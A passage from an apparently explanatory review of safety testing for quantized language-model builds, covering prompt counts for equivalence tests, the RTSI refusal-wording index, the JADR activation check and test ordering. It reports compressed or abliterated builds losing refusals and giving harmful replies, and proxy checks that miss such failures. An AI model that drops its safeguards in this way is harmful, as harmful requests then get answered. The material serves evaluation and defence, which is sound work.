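| 18% | 445 | 2,782 | 617 | 3,854 |

The numbers in the last two columns are higher because the build has to pass in both directions. Singh also uses the one-sided formula for two-sided equivalence, but an unchanged build would then have only about a 60% chance of passing.

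These figures are minimums. If the build has really lost 1 point, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 700 prompts, and ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 11,000. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. Pairing still greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If each version answered different prompts and refused half of them, ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 1,240 prompts per version.

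### Size and cost compared with capability tests

Kadadekar measured quality with 735 prompts per build, more than a safety test with a 5-point margin needs. He measured refusal rates with 220 prompts, which at an 18% flip rate could rule out only a loss of about 7 points or more.

A careful capability test is no smaller than a direct safety test. Singh calculates that showing a compressed model's MMLU accuracy is within 2 points of the original's takes 2,164 questions at the typical flip rate, and the same check on GSM8K takes 1,184. Developers seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had set a margin in advance. Among 309 comparisons from Red Hat's compressed Llama 3.1 models, 17% were close enough to certify within 2 points and 6% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because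 the test was small. The proxy rule therefore seems to require less testing partly because developers rarely prove that capability held.

At Kadadekar's speeds, comparing two versions takes about 1.3 hours with 445 prompts and 8 hours with 2,800. He rented a graphics processor for $0.77 an hour, so these comparisons would cost about $1 and $6. The developer can reuse the original's replies for every later build, which roughly halves the cost of each later comparison. Kaya ran a full study, including building the models and judging their replies, in about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory.

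Larger models cost more to run, and a developer needs a separate test for each safety property, including a test for stereotypes that uses open-ended answers. Several such tests would still cost little compared with the half-million evaluations Red Hat ran to check capability.

### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar designed the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) to pick out the builds that need full safety testing. It measures how far a build's refusals have drifted from the original's usual wording, using four features:

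- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals;
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, measured by entropy;
- the average length of a refusal in tokens.

The index is a weighted sum of the changes in these features:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i(\Delta f_i), \qquad w_i \propto |r_i|.$$

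Here $\Delta f_i$ is the change in feature $i$ from the original, and $\phi_i$ rescales its absolute size so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The weight $w_i$ depends on $r_i$, the correlation between that feature and the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43, with the most common opening's share falling by 33.5 points and the average refusal growing by 68 tokens.

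With the 0.10 cut-off, the index flags all ten hidden or near-hidden failures for full testing and leaves 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. The best single feature, the rate of different openings, flags nine of them.

These results are weaker than they look, because Kadadekar calibrated the index and tested it on the same 45 builds. He recalculated the weights and ranges 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and got the same result. But he kept the same features and cut-off, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. Even if the ten failures were a fresh sample, the 95% interval for the share caught would extend down to 72%. Kadadekar says anyone using the index with a different set-up must recalibrate it, and that a low score does not certify a build as safe.

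Choosing which builds to test by format name alone works almost as well as using the index. A developer who tested every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build would also catch all ten failures and would leave 22 builds untested, one fewer than with the index. This rule was also chosen after seeing the results, but applying it requires no model replies.

To use RTSI, a developer has to collect the model's replies to harmful prompts and identify the refusals before measuring their wording. Those first two steps are most of the work of testing the model directly, so the index can save labelling, but the developer still has to run the test.

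The developer could also count refusals in the replies by keyword. The ten failures are defined as builds whose keyword refusal rate fell by at least 10 points, so a 10-point limit on the drop would catch them all. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate caught only eight, so he must have used a different count or limit for that comparison.

The index also fails when a model stops refusing altogether, because there are no refusals to measure. Kadadekar applied it to published replies from two different models, one of which refused 79 of 100 requests while the other refused none. The formula gave 0.0, which nominally means low risk. He treats this as a case of insufficient data and notes that the index is meant for builds of a single model. But a build that had lost every refusal would cause the same problem.

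### Comparing internal recognition of danger

Prosvirnin and colleagues propose JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), a check that doesn't require the model to reply. It examines the model's activations after the prompt is processed and before any text is written. For each layer, it estimates 100 tokens that the activations make available for the reply, then counts how many are on a fixed list of safety words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The team used 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming.

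The recognition score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{safety}} = P\big[T(\text{harmful}) > T(\text{harmless})\big],$$

where $T$ is the count over all layers. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. A similar score, $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{compliance}}$, uses words such as "sure" and "step". The team combines the two into "safety headroom", $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{safety}} - (\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{compliance}} - 0.5)$, and compares each build's headroom with its original's.

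The method does distinguish very different models. Qwen3-4B scored 0.973 on recognition, while an abliterated copy scored 0.593 and gave harmful replies to 90.4% of the harmful prompts. At 8 bits, recognition changed by no more than about 0.011 in any of the six models tested. The 4-bit results for the four models without special safety modifications were less even:

| Model | Change in recognition | Change in headroom | Harmful replies | Refusals |
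|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend withholding a build if either internal score has measurably fallen. The clearest warnings concern the three Qwen3 builds, but none of them gave more harmful replies than its original, and all three refused slightly more often. The team argues that internal damage can appear before harmful behaviour does. That may be true, but showing it would require stronger attacks on these builds.

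The study also can't show whether JADR would detect a real failure, since harmful replies did not increase in any of the 4-bit builds. A model can detect a dangerous request and still comply, just as Kadadekar's builds kept their refusal direction after losing most of their refusals. JADR needs only one pass through the model per prompt and no judge. But Prosvirnin and colleagues describe it as a first gate rather than a safety certification, and the replies of builds that pass still need testing.

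### The order of capability and safety tests

According to Kadadekar, many developers test capability first and then reduce or postpone safety testing if the score holds. The danger comes from skipping the safety test. If every build has to pass both tests, their order affects only the cost of testing.

His figures allow a rough comparison. The quality tests took an average of 0.78 hours per model version and the safety tests 0.98 hours. Suppose that 5 of 45 builds fail on capability and 14 fail on safety, the number that his deployment protocol rejected:

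| Order | Average hours per build |
|---|---:|
| Capability first, then safety for builds that pass | 1.66 |
| Safety first, then capability for builds that pass | 1.52 |
| Both for every build | 1.76 |

Running the safety test first takes the least time here because it rejects more builds. Running the capability test first would be faster if more than about a quarter of the builds failed it. Either order saves at most 15 minutes per build compared with always running both tests.

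Kadadekar recommends running capability and safety tests in parallel, and the added information is worth the little extra work. Capability scores can help explain a safety result, as they did for the incoherent INT4 build of Qwen3-1.7B. Running both tests even when a build fails one would also show whether capability and safety fall together in a given model family. A quick check for broken files should still come before both tests. A few harmless prompts would have been enough to reject Kaya's failed GPTQ build.

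### Lighter tests for 8-bit builds

8-bit builds of strongly aligned models arguably need less testing. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tests whether random changes to a prompt can defeat a model's refusals, found that rounding weights and activations to 8 bits maintained safety. Rounding the weights to 4 bits tended to reduce it, by 10.5% in Llama 3. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows. As a rule of thumb, Prasad and Pal accept standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization for strongly aligned models.

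But that rule requires safety tests of the original model, and the evidence on 8-bit compression comes mostly from small models and standard methods. The service may also still use a 4-bit key-value cache. These are reasons to keep some direct safety testing of every build.

The sample-size formula gives a smaller number of prompts for that test when fewer labels flip. If 10% of labels flip, which is the top of Kaya's range for 8-bit builds, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 250 prompts instead of 445. Running 250 prompts takes about 45 minutes at Kadadekar's speeds. At a flip rate of 3%, the formula gives only 74 prompts, but it is unreliable there because the developer would expect just two or three flips. About 250 prompts is therefore a sensible minimum, with a larger test on new prompts if more flips are towards compliance than away from it.
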